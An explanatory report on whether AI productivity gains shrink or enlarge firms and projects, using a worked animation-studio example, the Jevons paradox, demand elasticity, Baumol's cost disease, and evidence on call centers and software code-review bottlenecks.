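# Whether AI Productivity Gains Will Shrink or Enlarge Organizations and Projects

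## What exactly can grow or shrink when AI makes work cheaper?

Generative AI, software that produces text, images, video or computer code on request, reduces the human labor that many tasks need. An organization can use it to do the same work with fewer people, or to take on more work while keeping its staff or even hiring. Economists have long argued about the same choice with earlier machines. *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) describes one camp that sees automation as the start of widespread joblessness and another that expects it to raise the demand for labor, as previous waves of technology did.

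Organizations complicate that argument because their size can be measured in more than one way. A company can lose half its staff and double its sales in the same year. Two people can then disagree about whether AI shrank the company, only because one counts employees and the other counts sales.

### A studio of 100 people

Suppose an animation studio employs 100 people and makes two films a year, each with 1,000 shots, which it sells for €6 million apiece. Each film has a staff of 50, of whom ten write, direct and record the voices, and 40 build the characters and sets, animate them and light them. Each employee costs €100,000 a year, and rent, computers and insurance come to another €1 million, so the studio takes in €12 million, spends €11 million and keeps €1 million. Four rivals of the same size make up the rest of the industry, which therefore has 500 workers, ten films a year and €60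 million in sales.

The studio now gets a tool that halves the labor in building, animating and lighting but doesn't help with writing, directing or voices. We assume for now that the tool is free. A film that needed 50 people now needs 30, because the ten who write, direct and voice it are all still needed, while the other work takes 20 people instead of 40. Total labor on the film therefore falls by 40 percent, less than the 50 percent drop in the tasks the tool helps with.

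The table gives the numbers for several possible responses, assuming that the price of a film stays at €6 million and that the rivals do not have the tool.

| Response | People in the studio | Films a year | People per film | Shots per film | Revenue | Share of industry sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tool | 100 | 2 | 50 | 1,000 | €12m | 20% |
| Same films, fewer people | 60 | 2 | 30 | 1,000 | €12m | 20% |
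| More films | 100 | 3.3 | 30 | 1,000 | €20m | 29% |
| More elaborate films | 100 | 2 | 50 | 2,000 | €12m | 20% |
| Three small studios (each) | 30 | 1 | 30 | 1,000 | €6m | 9% |
| Fewer people and more films | 90 | 3 | 30 | 1,000 | €18m | 30% |

The simplest response is to make the same two films with 60 people. Cartoon Brew's *AI Will Cut Animation Labor And Production Time By 90%* quotes Jeffrey Katzenberg, the former head of DreamWorks Animation, who said in November 2023 that a world-class animated film used to take 500 artists five years, and that in three years it would take less than a tenth of that. This would cut the labor for one film from 2,500 artist-years to under 250, but Katzenberg did not say how many films the industry would then make.

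If the studio keeps everyone, it can make ten films in three years instead of six, but the mix of jobs changes. Each film still needs its ten writers, directors and voice people, so the studio now needs about 33 of them instead of 20, and about 67 people for everything else instead of 80. The director James Cameron hoped for something similar in April 2025. No Film School's *James Cameron Wants to Cut Blockbuster Budgets in Half* reports that he wanted to halve the cost of effects-heavy films without "laying off half the staff". Artists would finish each shot twice as fast and go on to other work. His hope depends on somebody ordering twice as many shots.

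The studio can also put the whole saving into the films. Fifty people still work on each one, but the 40 who build, animate and light now complete 2,000 shots instead of 1,000, assuming the other ten can keep up. Employment and revenue stay the same, so someone looking only at the studio's accounts would conclude that the tool had no effect.

Finally, the studio may split into smaller firms. If 30 people can make a film, some staff may leave and start their own companies. In the table, three studios of 30 replace the old one, and each makes a film a year. Katzenberg expected something in this direction too, saying in the same remarks that AI would "commoditize things that are very inaccessible for artists and storytellers today", according to TheWrap's *Jeffrey Katzenberg Says Animated Films Costs Could Plummet 90% With AI*.

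### Five measures of scale

The columns of the table correspond roughly to five measures, and it pays to keep them separate.

Headcount per project is the number of people who work on one film, which falls from 50 to 30 in every response except making more elaborate films. Project scale is how much one film attempts, and it depends on the measure. If the studio makes the same 1,000-shot film with 30 people, the film is as big as before by output but 40 percent smaller by labor spending. A drop in budgets is therefore weak evidence that projects have become less ambitious. The number of projects is how many films the studio or the industry makes in a year.

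Two common measures of firm size are employees and revenue, and governments use both. According to the Council of the EU's *Support to small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs)*, a small company in the EU has fewer than 50 staff and a turnover of up to €10 million, and a medium-sized one has fewer than 250 staff and a turnover of up to €50 million. A company can meet a balance-sheet limit instead of the turnover limit. The old studio would count as medium-sized and each of its three successors as small.

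The United States sets its size limits for small businesses industry by industry. In August 2026 the Small Business Administration, the agency that decides which firms count as small for federal contracts and loans, proposed new limits (SBA, 2026). A semiconductor maker could have 2,800 employees and still be small, up from 1,250, while a firm that provides support services for raising animals could take in $71 million, up from $11 million. The proposal would also move 64 industries from a revenue limit to an employee limit. Automation and outsourcing complicate that move because they let firms with similar numbers of employees operate at very different economic scales, according to *What SBA’s New Size Standards Could Mean for Small Businesses* (2026), an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. The agency itself had worried in 2004 about firms with very high revenues and small workforces.

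Revenue is also a flawed measure of size, because it rises when each worker produces more. In 1954, the agency set its original limit for firms outside manufacturing at $1 million. CSIS reports the agency's calculation that this limit would be about $9.7 million today if adjusted for inflation, and $30.6 million if also adjusted for productivity growth. A firm whose productivity grew as fast as the economy's would therefore have about three times the inflation-adjusted revenue with the same number of staff.

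The last measure, industry concentration, is the share of an industry's sales or employment that its largest firms hold. Before the tool arrives, the four largest of the five studios make 80 percent of sales. When one studio breaks into three and the industry makes 11 films, that share drops to 73 percent. But concentration could rise among the companies that supply the studios or distribute their films, since all the new studios might rent their tool from one company or sell to one streaming service.

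The bottom row of the table shows that AI can make a studio smaller by one measure and larger by another. The studio lets ten people go and makes three films with the remaining 90. It wins the third commission from a rival because it delivers sooner. Its headcount falls by 10 percent, its revenue rises by 50 percent, and its share of industry sales goes from 20 to 30 percent. The rivals now make seven films with 350 people, so the industry still makes ten films but has 440 workers instead of 500. Concentration rises when measured by sales but barely changes when measured by employment, because the leading studio has a little over 20 percent of the industry's workers, almost exactly the same share as before.

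### Substitution and expansion

The first response involves only substitution, meaning that AI does work people did. The second and third also involve expansion, meaning that cheaper work makes more projects, or larger ones, worth attempting. In both, expansion exactly offsets substitution, so the studio's headcount stays the same.

Acemoglu and Restrepo call these forces the displacement effect and the productivity effect. (Their "substitution effect" is a different idea, a shift between labor and capital when the relative prices of their tasks change.) In their framework, production is a set of tasks, and either people or capital, which includes machines and software, can perform each one. Automation moves some tasks from people to capital, which is the displacement effect. It also raises the value of what the industry produces, which increases the demand for people in the remaining tasks.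 This is the productivity effect. Labor receives a smaller share of the increased value.

They measure demand for labor by total wages, which equal the value of production multiplied by labor's share of it. The studio in the bottom row is an example, if we use revenue to approximate the value of production. Its revenue rose from €12 million to €18 million, but its total wages fell from €10 million to €9 million because labor's share dropped from 83 percent to 50 percent.

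How much AI substitutes for labor depends on more than what the AI can do. *AI and the Economy* (2026), a general overview, lists as factors the cost of AI relative to labor, the quality of its output, regulation, customer preferences and how routine the tasks are. If audiences paid extra for hand-drawn films, the studio would keep some of its artists even if it had a very good AI tool.

Expansion may not make up for the lost tasks. Suppose the tool's maker charges €1.9 million per film, and the tool replaces 20 people who cost €2 million. The studio still saves money by buying it, but the film's cost falls only from €5 million to €4.9 million. Customers will order few, if any, more films over a 2 percent saving, and 20 people per film still lose their work. Acemoglu and Restrepo call such tools "so-so technologies" and consider them a greater threat to employment than brilliant ones, which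 would replace the same 20 people but make films much cheaper. Their argument assumes that both kinds of tool replace the same tasks. A more capable tool might also take over the writing and directing, leaving fewer tasks in which extra demand could create work for people.

Labor can also gain from new work. The studio may need people to check the tool's shots for errors, a job that did not exist before. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's framework, new tasks in which people have the advantage always raise the demand for labor.

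### Costs, prices and demand

The amount of expansion depends partly on which costs fall. A fixed cost stays the same however much a firm produces, like the studio's €1 million for rent, computers and insurance. Marginal cost is the cost of making one more unit. One more film used to cost the studio €5 million in wages, and with the free tool it costs €3 million.

The same expense can be a marginal cost to one business and a fixed cost to another. When a streaming service commissions a film, the whole price is a fixed cost, because the service pays it before anyone watches, and each additional viewer adds almost nothing. A tool that makes films cheaper to produce therefore helps small studios by lowering the cost of entering the market, but whoever makes a popular film still benefits from being able to serve any number of viewers with it.

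The free tool raises the profit of the studio in the bottom row of the table eightfold, to €8 million, but that will not last if rivals can get the same tool and cut their prices. Suppose they do, and the price of a film falls by 40 percent, from €6 million to €3.6 million, in line with the fall in the labor needed to make it. The number of jobs in the industry then depends on how many more films buyers order.

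Economists measure this response by the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one percent. If the elasticity, ε, is the same at every price, buyers will order 10 × (6 / 3.6)^ε films a year. Each film needs 30 people, so with an elasticity of 0.5 the industry makes about 13 films and employs about 387 people instead of 500, while with an elasticity of 2 it makes about 28 films and employs about 833. Jobs are neither lost nor gained at an elasticity of exactly 1, because buyers order about 17 films and spend the same €60 million as before, which pays for the same 500 jobs.

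Counting films can understate how much demand grows when animation gets cheaper. If buyers keep paying €6 million but ask for more elaborate films, the number of films stays at ten even though demand for animation has grown.

The dividing line of 1 also depends on the example's assumption that AI is a tool that makes people faster. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) instead simulates a labor market in which AI workers apply for positions themselves. Growing firms put them in new positions, while firms that cannot grow use them to replace people. Unemployment in the simulation rose by 7.2 percentage points with an elasticity of 1.5, but by only 0.7 points with an elasticity of 4. In the low-elasticity case, people lost roughly 22 jobs on balance, 13 of them because firms hired fewer people. Firms also dismissed 22 people per run, but most of them found jobs again, so layoffs accounted for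 the smaller part of the net loss. These figures follow from the model's assumptions and do not measure any real labor market.

Much of the economics of this subject addresses questions that the studio example leaves open. The rebound effect is the share of a saving that people use up by buying more of the cheaper product. Cost disease concerns what happens to the cost of work that does not get faster, such as that of the ten writers, directors and voice people on each film. The theory of superstar markets deals with which films get the audience when there are many more to choose from. Whether 90 people work in one studio or in three is a question about the limits of the firm, which the economist Ronald Coase explained by the cost of dealing with outside suppliers.

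## When does cheaper work lead to more workers instead of fewer?

In the animation example, an elasticity of 2 meant that the industry hired more people although each film needed fewer. The English economist William Stanley Jevons made a similar argument about coal in *The Coal Question* (1865). He argued that Britain would burn more coal as steam engines got more work out of each ton, because better engines made steam power cheaper, industry found more uses for it, and the extra use outweighed the saving. "It is the very economy of its use which leads to its extensive consumption," he wrote, as quoted in Monthly Review's *Capitalism and the Curse of Energy Efficiency*. John Maynard Keynes called his argument about coal consumption "over-strained and exaggerated" in 1936, according to *William Stanley Jevons and The Coal Question* (2014), but the point about efficiency has lasted, and economists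 now call it the Jevons paradox.

### How much of an energy saving comes back

Suppose a driver covers 10,000 kilometers a year on 1,000 liters of gasoline, then buys a car that needs half as much per kilometer. At the same distance, the driver would save 500 liters. But driving is now cheaper, so the driver covers 12,000 kilometers, burns 600 liters and saves only 400. The rebound effect is the share of the expected saving lost to extra driving, here 20 percent. At 20,000 kilometers it would be 100 percent. Beyond that, the driver would burn more gasoline than before, which economists call backfire.

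The extra driving is only the direct part of the rebound. *Energy efficiency and economy-wide rebound effects* (Brockway, Sorrell and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes it from two other effects. The driver may spend the money saved on other goods that take energy to make (indirect rebound). And if many people buy efficient cars, the price of gasoline falls and everyone has a reason to use more of it (macroeconomic rebound).

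Rebound estimates tend to be higher when they include more of these effects. *The rebound effect in road transport*, a meta-analysis of 76 studies, puts the direct rebound at about 12 percent in the short run and 32 percent in the long run. *How to Explain the Huge Differences in Rebound Estimates* (Schütt, Jacksohn and colleagues, 2025) combines 43 studies of households and finds an average of 41 to 52 percent for direct and indirect effects together. For whole economies, Brockway and colleagues report a mean of 58 percent across 21 studies that simulate an economy's markets together, and 71 percent across 12 studies that use other methods.

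Researchers still disagree about whether efficiency gains increase energy use across a whole economy. Berner, Bruns and colleagues (2022), in *Do energy efficiency improvements reduce energy use?*, estimated a rebound of 78 to 101 percent after two years in France, Germany, Italy, the UK and the US. Stern (2025), in *The rebound effect*, notes that some recent studies find a rebound of about 100 percent but considers the question unsettled. Most of this research supports a large partial rebound, so Jevons's stronger claim looks more like a possible outcome than a general law.

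Rebound also varies widely around the averages. In the simulations that Brockway and colleagues review, one estimate is roughly 30 percent for the UK and another is more than 100 percent for Scotland. Most of the gap comes from exports. Scotland sells a lot of electricity to England and Wales, so when its producers become more efficient they can expand into a much larger neighboring market, which the UK as a whole cannot do. A region or firm can therefore see backfire even when the wider market does not, and jobs can likewise grow in one region or firm without growing across the wider market.

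### The condition for labor

To apply this to labor, suppose that each worker produces A times as much as before. Wages stay the same and are the only cost, and competition forces firms to pass the whole saving on to their customers. The price then falls to 1/A of its old level. If demand has a constant elasticity ε, customers buy A^ε times as much. Each unit takes 1/A as much labor, so employment changes by a factor of

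A^ε × 1/A = A^(ε − 1)

This gives the same dividing line at ε = 1 as in the animation example.

An elasticity above 1 may not be enough to raise employment if firms have costs other than wages. Suppose labor is half the cost of a product, and rent, equipment and materials are the other half. Doubling productivity halves the labor cost of each unit but cuts the price by only 25 percent. With ε = 2, customers buy (1/0.75)² = 1.78 times as much. Since each unit needs half as much labor, employment falls by about 11 percent. The table compares the two cases when productivity doubles.

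| Elasticity | Sales, if labor is the whole cost | Jobs, if labor is the whole cost | Sales, if labor is half the cost | Jobs, if labor is half the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +41% | −29% | +15% | −42% |
| 1 | +100% | 0% | +33% | −33% |
| 2 | +300% | +100% | +78% | −11% |

When productivity doubles, keeping the same number of jobs requires an elasticity of about 2.4 if labor is half the cost and about 5.2 if it is a quarter. In the animation example, a film's whole €6 million price fell by 40 percent, although wages made up only €5 million of it. If the price fell only by the €2 million saved in wages, to €4 million, an elasticity of 2 would give 675 jobs instead of 833.

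Firms may also keep part of the saving as profit, so prices fall less and customers have less reason to buy more. But AI can make a product better or faster to deliver, which may raise demand without a price cut.

All of this assumes that people still do some of the work. Bessen (2019) derives the same dividing line at 1 in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, but points out that demand for a product no longer helps its workers once machines do the entire job. He considered this rare. Of the 271 occupations in the 1950 US census, he found only one, elevator operator, that had disappeared by 2010 largely because of automation. But AI can now do many more kinds of tasks than it could in 2019, so that record is now a less reliable guide.

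### Textiles, steel and cars

In the nineteenth century, output per worker in American cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold, and consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold. Going by those two figures alone, the industry needed more than three times as many workers at the end as at the beginning. Steel and car making also added jobs for decades while productivity rose quickly.

Employment then fell. In 1958, American mills that wove cotton and synthetic cloth employed over 300,000 production workers, and the steel industry employed over 500,000. By 2011, they employed 16,000 and 100,000. Imports took some of the jobs, especially from the 1990s on, but Bessen attributes most of the decline since the 1950s to technology and changing demand. Productivity had been rising all along, so it can't by itself explain why employment first grew and then fell. He argues that employment fell because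 demand became much less elastic, as his rough estimates show.

| Industry | Early elasticity | Late elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton textiles | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
| Cars | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

People value some uses of a product more than others. They will pay a high price for a first set of clothes, less for a second set, and less still for curtains. When cloth is expensive, many people go without things they want, so a lower price leads to many new purchases. Once everyone has enough clothes and curtains, a further price cut adds few sales.

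In one of the demand curves that Bessen works through, the quantity sold at price p is e^(−p), where e is about 2.718. The elasticity equals the price, and if wages are fixed and labor is the only cost, employment is proportional to p × e^(−p). Suppose productivity doubles repeatedly, halving the price each time. When the price falls from 4 to 2, employment grows to 3.7 times its old level. The next halving, from 2 to 1, adds 36 percent. From 1 to 0.5, employment falls by 18 percent, and from 0.5 to 0.25 it falls by another 36 percent. Productivity doubles at every step, but employment grows only until the price, and therefore the elasticity, falls to 1.

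Bessen's model closely tracks the rise and fall of employment in the three industries, but it leaves out new substitutes and new products. It also overestimates jobs in textiles after 1995 and in steel after 1982, when imports cut into American production. And it is fairly easy to fit a smooth curve to long trends of falling prices and rising purchases. The history is good evidence that demand can saturate, but weaker evidence about how soon it would do so in another industry.

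Bessen's argument implies that AI will increase jobs where many people want something they can't yet afford, and reduce them where customers already have about as much as they want. When demand is elastic, faster progress makes employment grow faster, but it also brings saturation closer. This is partly why he limited his analysis to the next ten or twenty years. Unmet demand for legal or medical services, for example, could run out once AI makes them much cheaper.

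### Call centers

Customer support is a useful current case because AI can both help support workers and replace them. A 2025 study found that AI assistance helped support workers solve 15 percent more problems per hour, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026).

Call center employment is still growing in the Philippines, a center of the outsourced call business. The country's industry association reports that contact centers and related businesses added about 60,000 workers in 2025, for a total of 1.68 million. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, called the trend "Jevons paradox in action", arguing that AI makes calls cheaper, so companies buy more of them (Rogelberg, 2026, *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor*). He pointed out that employment in Philippine call centers rose every year from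 2016 to 2025 and nearly doubled. However, most of those years came before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so AI chatbots can't explain most of the growth.

Worldwide, however, call center employment has fallen. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, an October 2026 analysis by the workforce data company Revelio Labs, found 5.3 percent fewer people in call centers than at the peak in December 2023. Headcount had fallen year over year for eight quarters in a row, the first such run since the data began in 2009, and the latest drop was the steepest. The decline began in rich countries at about the time AI chatbots spread.

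Both sets of figures can be right. If a company closes a support office in Ohio and moves only some of the jobs to Manila, employment rises in the Philippines but falls worldwide. As in the Scottish electricity example, Philippine firms can win work from a much larger market, so they may grow even if lower prices barely increase total demand for calls. Growth across the whole industry would support Slok's reading, but the global figures show a decline. They still leave open questions about poorer countries. Revelio Labs found that call center employment in middle-income countries had stalled or declined since ChatGPT's launch, while other office work there kept growing. That is hard to reconcile with steady Philippine growth unless the Philippines is an exception.

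The global decline of 5.3 percent is about what inelastic demand would produce. If all call centers became 15 percent more productive and cut their prices to match, employment would fall by about 7 percent at a demand elasticity of 0.5. But nobody knows how many people the industry would have hired without AI, and the calculation leaves out workers replaced by chatbots that answer customers on their own. Measuring AI's effect requires a comparison with similar work that AI has not changed, so the contrast with other office jobs is better evidence than the global decline.

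The Philippine total has the same weakness. Employment in the country's wider outsourcing industry grew by 3.7 percent in 2025, and the industry has cut its 2028 target from 2.5 million workers to at most 2.14 million. The Straits Times describes the cut as partly a correction of a very ambitious target, which would have required growth of 9.6 percent a year. American proposals to discourage companies from moving call centers abroad may also be making clients cautious.

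### Software developers

Software could be a better candidate for Jevons's effect. Many organizations want programs they can't justify paying for, so software may have a large unmet demand, as textiles did in 1810. Wages are also a large part of the cost of writing software, so gains in productivity are more likely to lower its price.

The evidence so far doesn't show whether demand is elastic enough. In August 2026, a Stanford study of US payroll data found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI was lagging behind that of their peers in less exposed ones, mostly because firms were hiring less, The Straits Times reports. Programming is clearly exposed, but the study compares exposed occupations as a group, and the researchers call their findings descriptive, not causal. Weak hiring of beginners could mean that customers aren't ordering enough additional software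 to keep everyone busy. It could also mean that firms now want experienced developers who can direct AI and check its code, while total employment holds steady or grows. Distinguishing between these explanations would require data on how much software firms buy at the new prices and how many developers of all ages they employ.

In a June 2026 assessment cited in the same article, Yale's Budget Lab found no clear relationship between AI use and changes in US employment or unemployment.

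### A team that grows before it shrinks

Automation can also turn job growth into job loss even if the elasticity of demand stays the same. *AI and the Research Team* (Fourie, 2026) shows this with a model of a research team, tests the model, and uses it to forecast when team size will peak.

The team has a leader, who chooses projects and judges results, and members, who do the hands-on work that Fourie calls execution, such as writing code, collecting data and running experiments. The leader has a fixed amount of attention to divide among projects. The best way to divide it is in proportion to the execution in each project, and the output of the whole team is then

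C^(1 − β) × X^β

where X is the total amount of execution, C is the quality of the leader's judgment, and β is a number between 0 and 1. With β = 0.6, twice as much execution produces about 52 percent more output. It does not double output because the leader's attention gets spread more thinly.

Each unit of execution consists of many tasks, and AI takes them over one after another, starting with the easiest. Let s be the share that AI does, and suppose that AI costs a tenth as much as a person for the same task. If a unit costs 1 when people do everything, it now costs

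(1 − s) + 0.1s = 1 − 0.9s

The team keeps adding execution until one more unit is worth no more than it costs. Since output rises with X^0.6, the value of one more unit falls with X^(−0.4), and the best amount of execution is proportional to the unit cost raised to the power of −2.5. People do only the share 1 − s of this work. Headcount, leaving out the leader and counting the original number of members as 1, is therefore

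(1 − s) / (1 − 0.9s)^2.5

| Share of tasks automated | Cost of one unit | Amount of execution | Headcount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 4.5 | 2.2 |
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 64 | 6.4 |
| 0.926 | 0.17 | 88 | 6.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.11 | 255 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 316 | 0 |

A team that starts with ten members grows to 22 when AI does half of the tasks and peaks at about 65. It then shrinks to 25 when AI does 99 percent of the tasks, and to the leader alone when AI does all of them.

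Early on, automation removes a small part of each member's work but makes the team want much more work done. When s goes from 0 to 0.5, people do half as much per unit, while the number of units grows four and a half times. Near the end, the proportions change. Going from 90 to 99 percent automation cuts the human part of each unit by nine-tenths, from 0.1 to 0.01, but the amount of execution only quadruples. In general, if r is the cost of AI relative to a person, headcount peaks when the automated share reaches

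(β − r) / (β × (1 − r))

With β = 0.6 and r = 0.1, this is 0.926. Fourie proves that there is at most one peak when prices are fixed.

The model is closely related to the condition for labor above, because the power of 2.5 means that the team's demand for execution has an elasticity of 2.5, well above 1. But headcount falls from the start if AI costs more than β times as much as a person, or 60 percent as much in this example. The animation tool that cost €1.9 million and replaced €2 million of wages would therefore shrink a team at every stage.

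The rise is this large partly because of several other assumptions. One is that wages stay the same however many people the teams hire. This is reasonable for one laboratory, but if every laboratory wanted six times as many researchers, they would have to pay more to attract them. If wages doubled while the price of AI stayed the same, a unit at 90 percent automation would cost 0.29 instead of 0.19, and headcount would be 2.2 times its original level instead of 6.4 times.

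The model also assigns the same value to every result, even though the team at its peak produces almost 15 times as much as at the beginning. This may hold for one small team whose work hardly affects the market. If all teams expand together and sell to the same customers, the price will fall. With an elasticity of 2 for the final product and a fixed number of teams, the same calculation gives a peak of only about 1.25 times the original headcount, at 74 percent automation. With an elasticity of 1, headcount never rises. The sixfold growth in the table therefore describes one successful team better than it describes an industry.

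Cheaper AI delays the peak in headcount because it makes expansion more attractive at every stage. But Fourie notes in his paper's appendix that if prices fall while AI becomes more capable, the proof of a single peak no longer holds, and a sharp price cut could make headcount rise again after a decline.

Headcount falls to zero only if AI can do every task. If 5 percent of the tasks always need a person, headcount peaks at 6.5 times its original level and then settles at 6.2 times. If 20 percent do, it rises to 4.8 times and never falls. At the prices in the table, the threshold between these two outcomes is 7.4 percent. Above it, a team keeps growing as AI improves, because the extra projects all need people for the tasks AI can't do.

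## What stays expensive when generation becomes cheap?

In the animation example, the tool did not speed up writing, directing or voice work. The economists William Baumol and William Bowen studied work of this kind in *Performing Arts* (1966). They traced the constant cost pressure on theaters and orchestras to the technology of live performance, which "leaves little room for labor-saving innovations".

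### The string quartet

A Beethoven string quartet still takes four musicians and about as long to play as when he wrote it, yet musicians now earn far more. Chicago Booth's *Diagnosing William Baumol’s Cost Disease* explains that other industries compete for the same people, so quartets have to pay more to keep them.

Baumol and Bowen put productivity growth in the wider economy at roughly 2 percent a year over half a century, which multiplies output per hour by about 2.7. Suppose a factory worker makes one radio an hour at the start, and an hour's wage buys one radio. A 45-minute performance by four musicians takes three hours of paid work, excluding rehearsals, so it costs as much as three radios. Fifty years later the factory worker makes 2.7 radios an hour, and everyone's hourly wage has risen to match. The performance still takes three hours of work, but it now costs as much as about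 eight radios. This rise in cost relative to radios is called the cost disease. The concert is no less affordable for the factory worker, who still pays for it with three hours' wages.

Nordhaus, in *Baumol's Diseases*, tested the idea on US industries from 1948 to 2001. In industries with slow productivity growth, prices clearly rose and output fell relative to other industries. These industries' share of the economy still grew, which tended to slow overall productivity growth. Outside manufacturing, hours and employment tended to grow more slowly in the industries where productivity grew fastest.

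### The same arithmetic inside a project

Suppose a project costs 100. Half is spent on generation, such as drafting code, text or images, and half on tasks that AI does not do, such as deciding what to make, checking it and getting it approved. The table shows the project's cost as generation gets cheaper.

| Cost of generation | Cost of other tasks | Total | Other tasks as a share of the total |
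|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (before AI) | 50 | 100 | 50% |
| 25 (half the cost) | 50 | 75 | 67% |
| 5 (ten times cheaper) | 50 | 55 | 91% |
| 0.5 (a hundred times cheaper) | 50 | 50.5 | 99% |
| 0 (free) | 50 | 50 | 100% |

Suppose a project costs 100, split evenly between generation and other tasks. The first tenfold improvement in generation saves 45, the next saves only 4.5, and even free generation would save no more than half the original cost. Once generation costs 5, halving the cost of the other tasks saves 25, while further progress in generation can save at most 5. The cost disease can also reduce the saving. If the people who do the other tasks become scarce and their pay rises by 20 percent, the project costs 65 instead of 55.

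Cheap generation therefore changes who works on a project even when the number of people stays the same. Suppose that 100 people did the original work, 50 of them in generation, that wages are the only cost, and that the price falls to 55. The next table shows the result at different price elasticities of demand.

| Price elasticity of demand | Projects, compared with before | People in generation | People in other tasks | Total |
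|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 5 | 50 | 55 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 7 | 67 | 74 |
| 1 | 1.8 | 9 | 91 | 100 |
| 2 | 3.3 | 17 | 165 | 182 |

Unless demand is completely inelastic, more people work on the bottleneck tasks than before, even in the row where total employment falls by a quarter. But the table's figures hold only if the organization can find those people. If only 60 people can do the checking and approving, the organization can complete 1.2 times as many projects as before, with 66 people in all, and can't meet any demand beyond that.

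### Weak links

Growth economists describe whole economies in a similar way. Their models use the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. (It is a different quantity from the price elasticity of demand.) With two tasks, where G is the amount of generated work and H the amount of human work, output is

Y = (G^((σ − 1)/σ) + H^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1))

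When σ is below 1, the tasks are complements, and each limits what the other can achieve. The formula is simplest at σ = 0.5, where it becomes

Y = 1 / (1/G + 1/H)

If G and H are both 2, output is 1. Raising G to 20 lifts output to 1.82, and unlimited generation lifts it only to 2, the amount of human work. (The match with the 1.8 projects in the table is a coincidence. There the organization moved people into the bottleneck tasks, while here the amount of human work stays fixed.)

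The ceiling depends heavily on σ. If both tasks matter equally at the start, output changes as follows.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output with ten times as much generation | Output with unlimited generation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| 0.3 | 1.34 | 1.35 |
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 2 |
| 2 | 4.33 | no limit |

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) uses the same formula with many tasks and sets σ at 0.3. As evidence, it cites computers, whose share of income in American private business fell from 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent. Businesses had vastly more computing power than before, but its price fell so far that they spent a smaller share of their income on it, as a low elasticity predicts.

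Aghion, Jones and Jones make the link to Baumol in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. As in Acemoglu and Restrepo's framework, automation reduces labor's share of income. But automated goods also get cheaper, and when σ is below 1, people spend a smaller share of their income on them. In one of their simulations, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year, yet labor still ends up with about two-thirds of income because the few tasks left to people are essential and expensive.

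Another version of the argument concerns quality. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) recounts that the economist Michael Kremer named his 1993 O-ring theory after the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In the theory's simplest form, a product works only if every task succeeds, so the tasks' chances of success multiply. With ten tasks that each succeed 90 percent of the time, the product works 35 percent of the time. If AI makes nine of them perfect, the product works 90 percent of the time. Making the last task perfect would then add 10 percentage points, compared with only 4 before AI improved the others. Careful people therefore become more valuable in the remaining tasks as AI improves the rest.

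Charles Jones, who co-wrote both growth models, has also estimated how weak links would affect the whole economy. In one illustration that Conversable Economist reports, AI replaces all cognitive labor, half of the economy's inputs, and GDP rises by only 19 percent. The formula above gives the same figure when half of the tasks become unlimited and σ is 0.2. If σ were 0.5, GDP would double, so the result depends largely on σ, which economists can estimate only roughly.

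### Where software projects get stuck

Software provides the best evidence on today's bottlenecks, because programmers adopted AI early and their tools record every step from the first line of code to the finished product. Demirer, Musolff and Yang's *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, and compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from a year earlier. Agents that write code alongside the developer raised lines of code by 741 percent, pull requests (batches of changes submitted for review) by 65 percent, and releases of finished software by only 20 percent.

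Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, close to the value Jones and Tonetti assume for the economy. But lines of code are a poor measure of work, and an agent that writes verbose code would produce part of the same pattern without any bottleneck. The drop from pull requests to releases is harder to explain by verbosity.

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) compares early and late adopters among about 700 firms. In the August version, coding agents raised lines of code by 30 percent but had no statistically significant effect on finished tasks, and the estimates ruled out a gain above 12 percent. *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) summarizes a November update, in which code rose by 44 percent and finished tasks by 13.7 percent, a borderline result. The new estimate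 for finished tasks is above the old upper limit, so the size of the gain remains uncertain. In both versions, finished tasks grew much less than code did.

Much of the difference comes from review, in which a second developer checks a change before it joins the main program. According to the November figures, approval took 56 percent longer after firms adopted agents, and reviewers wrote 39 percent more comments on each change. Work also shifted to this bottleneck, as in the table above, with coding labor falling by 22.7 percent and review labor rising by 43.4 percent. The August version found no significant change in total employment and ruled out a fall of more than 2.9 percent.

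Review capacity is hard to expand by hiring because new employees need time to learn the system. In 82.8 percent of cases the reviewer already knew the part of the code under review, and Woodruff concludes that review capacity depends on how many people in the firm understand each part of the system. Meanwhile, the review queue is growing. *What are code reviews even for?* (Houck, 2026) reports that at Meta, changes per developer rose by 51 percent in a year and the lines in each change by 106 percent, while the share of changes that reviewers got to within 24 hours fell.

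Surveys also identify checking as a bottleneck, but some of their sponsors sell tools for that work. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey in which 45 percent of 377 engineers and managers called review capacity the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, paid for the survey. *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (InfoQ, 2026) describes another, which found that the main bottleneck had moved to debugging, understanding and maintaining code. Its sponsor, Undo, sells tools for tracing the causes of bugs.

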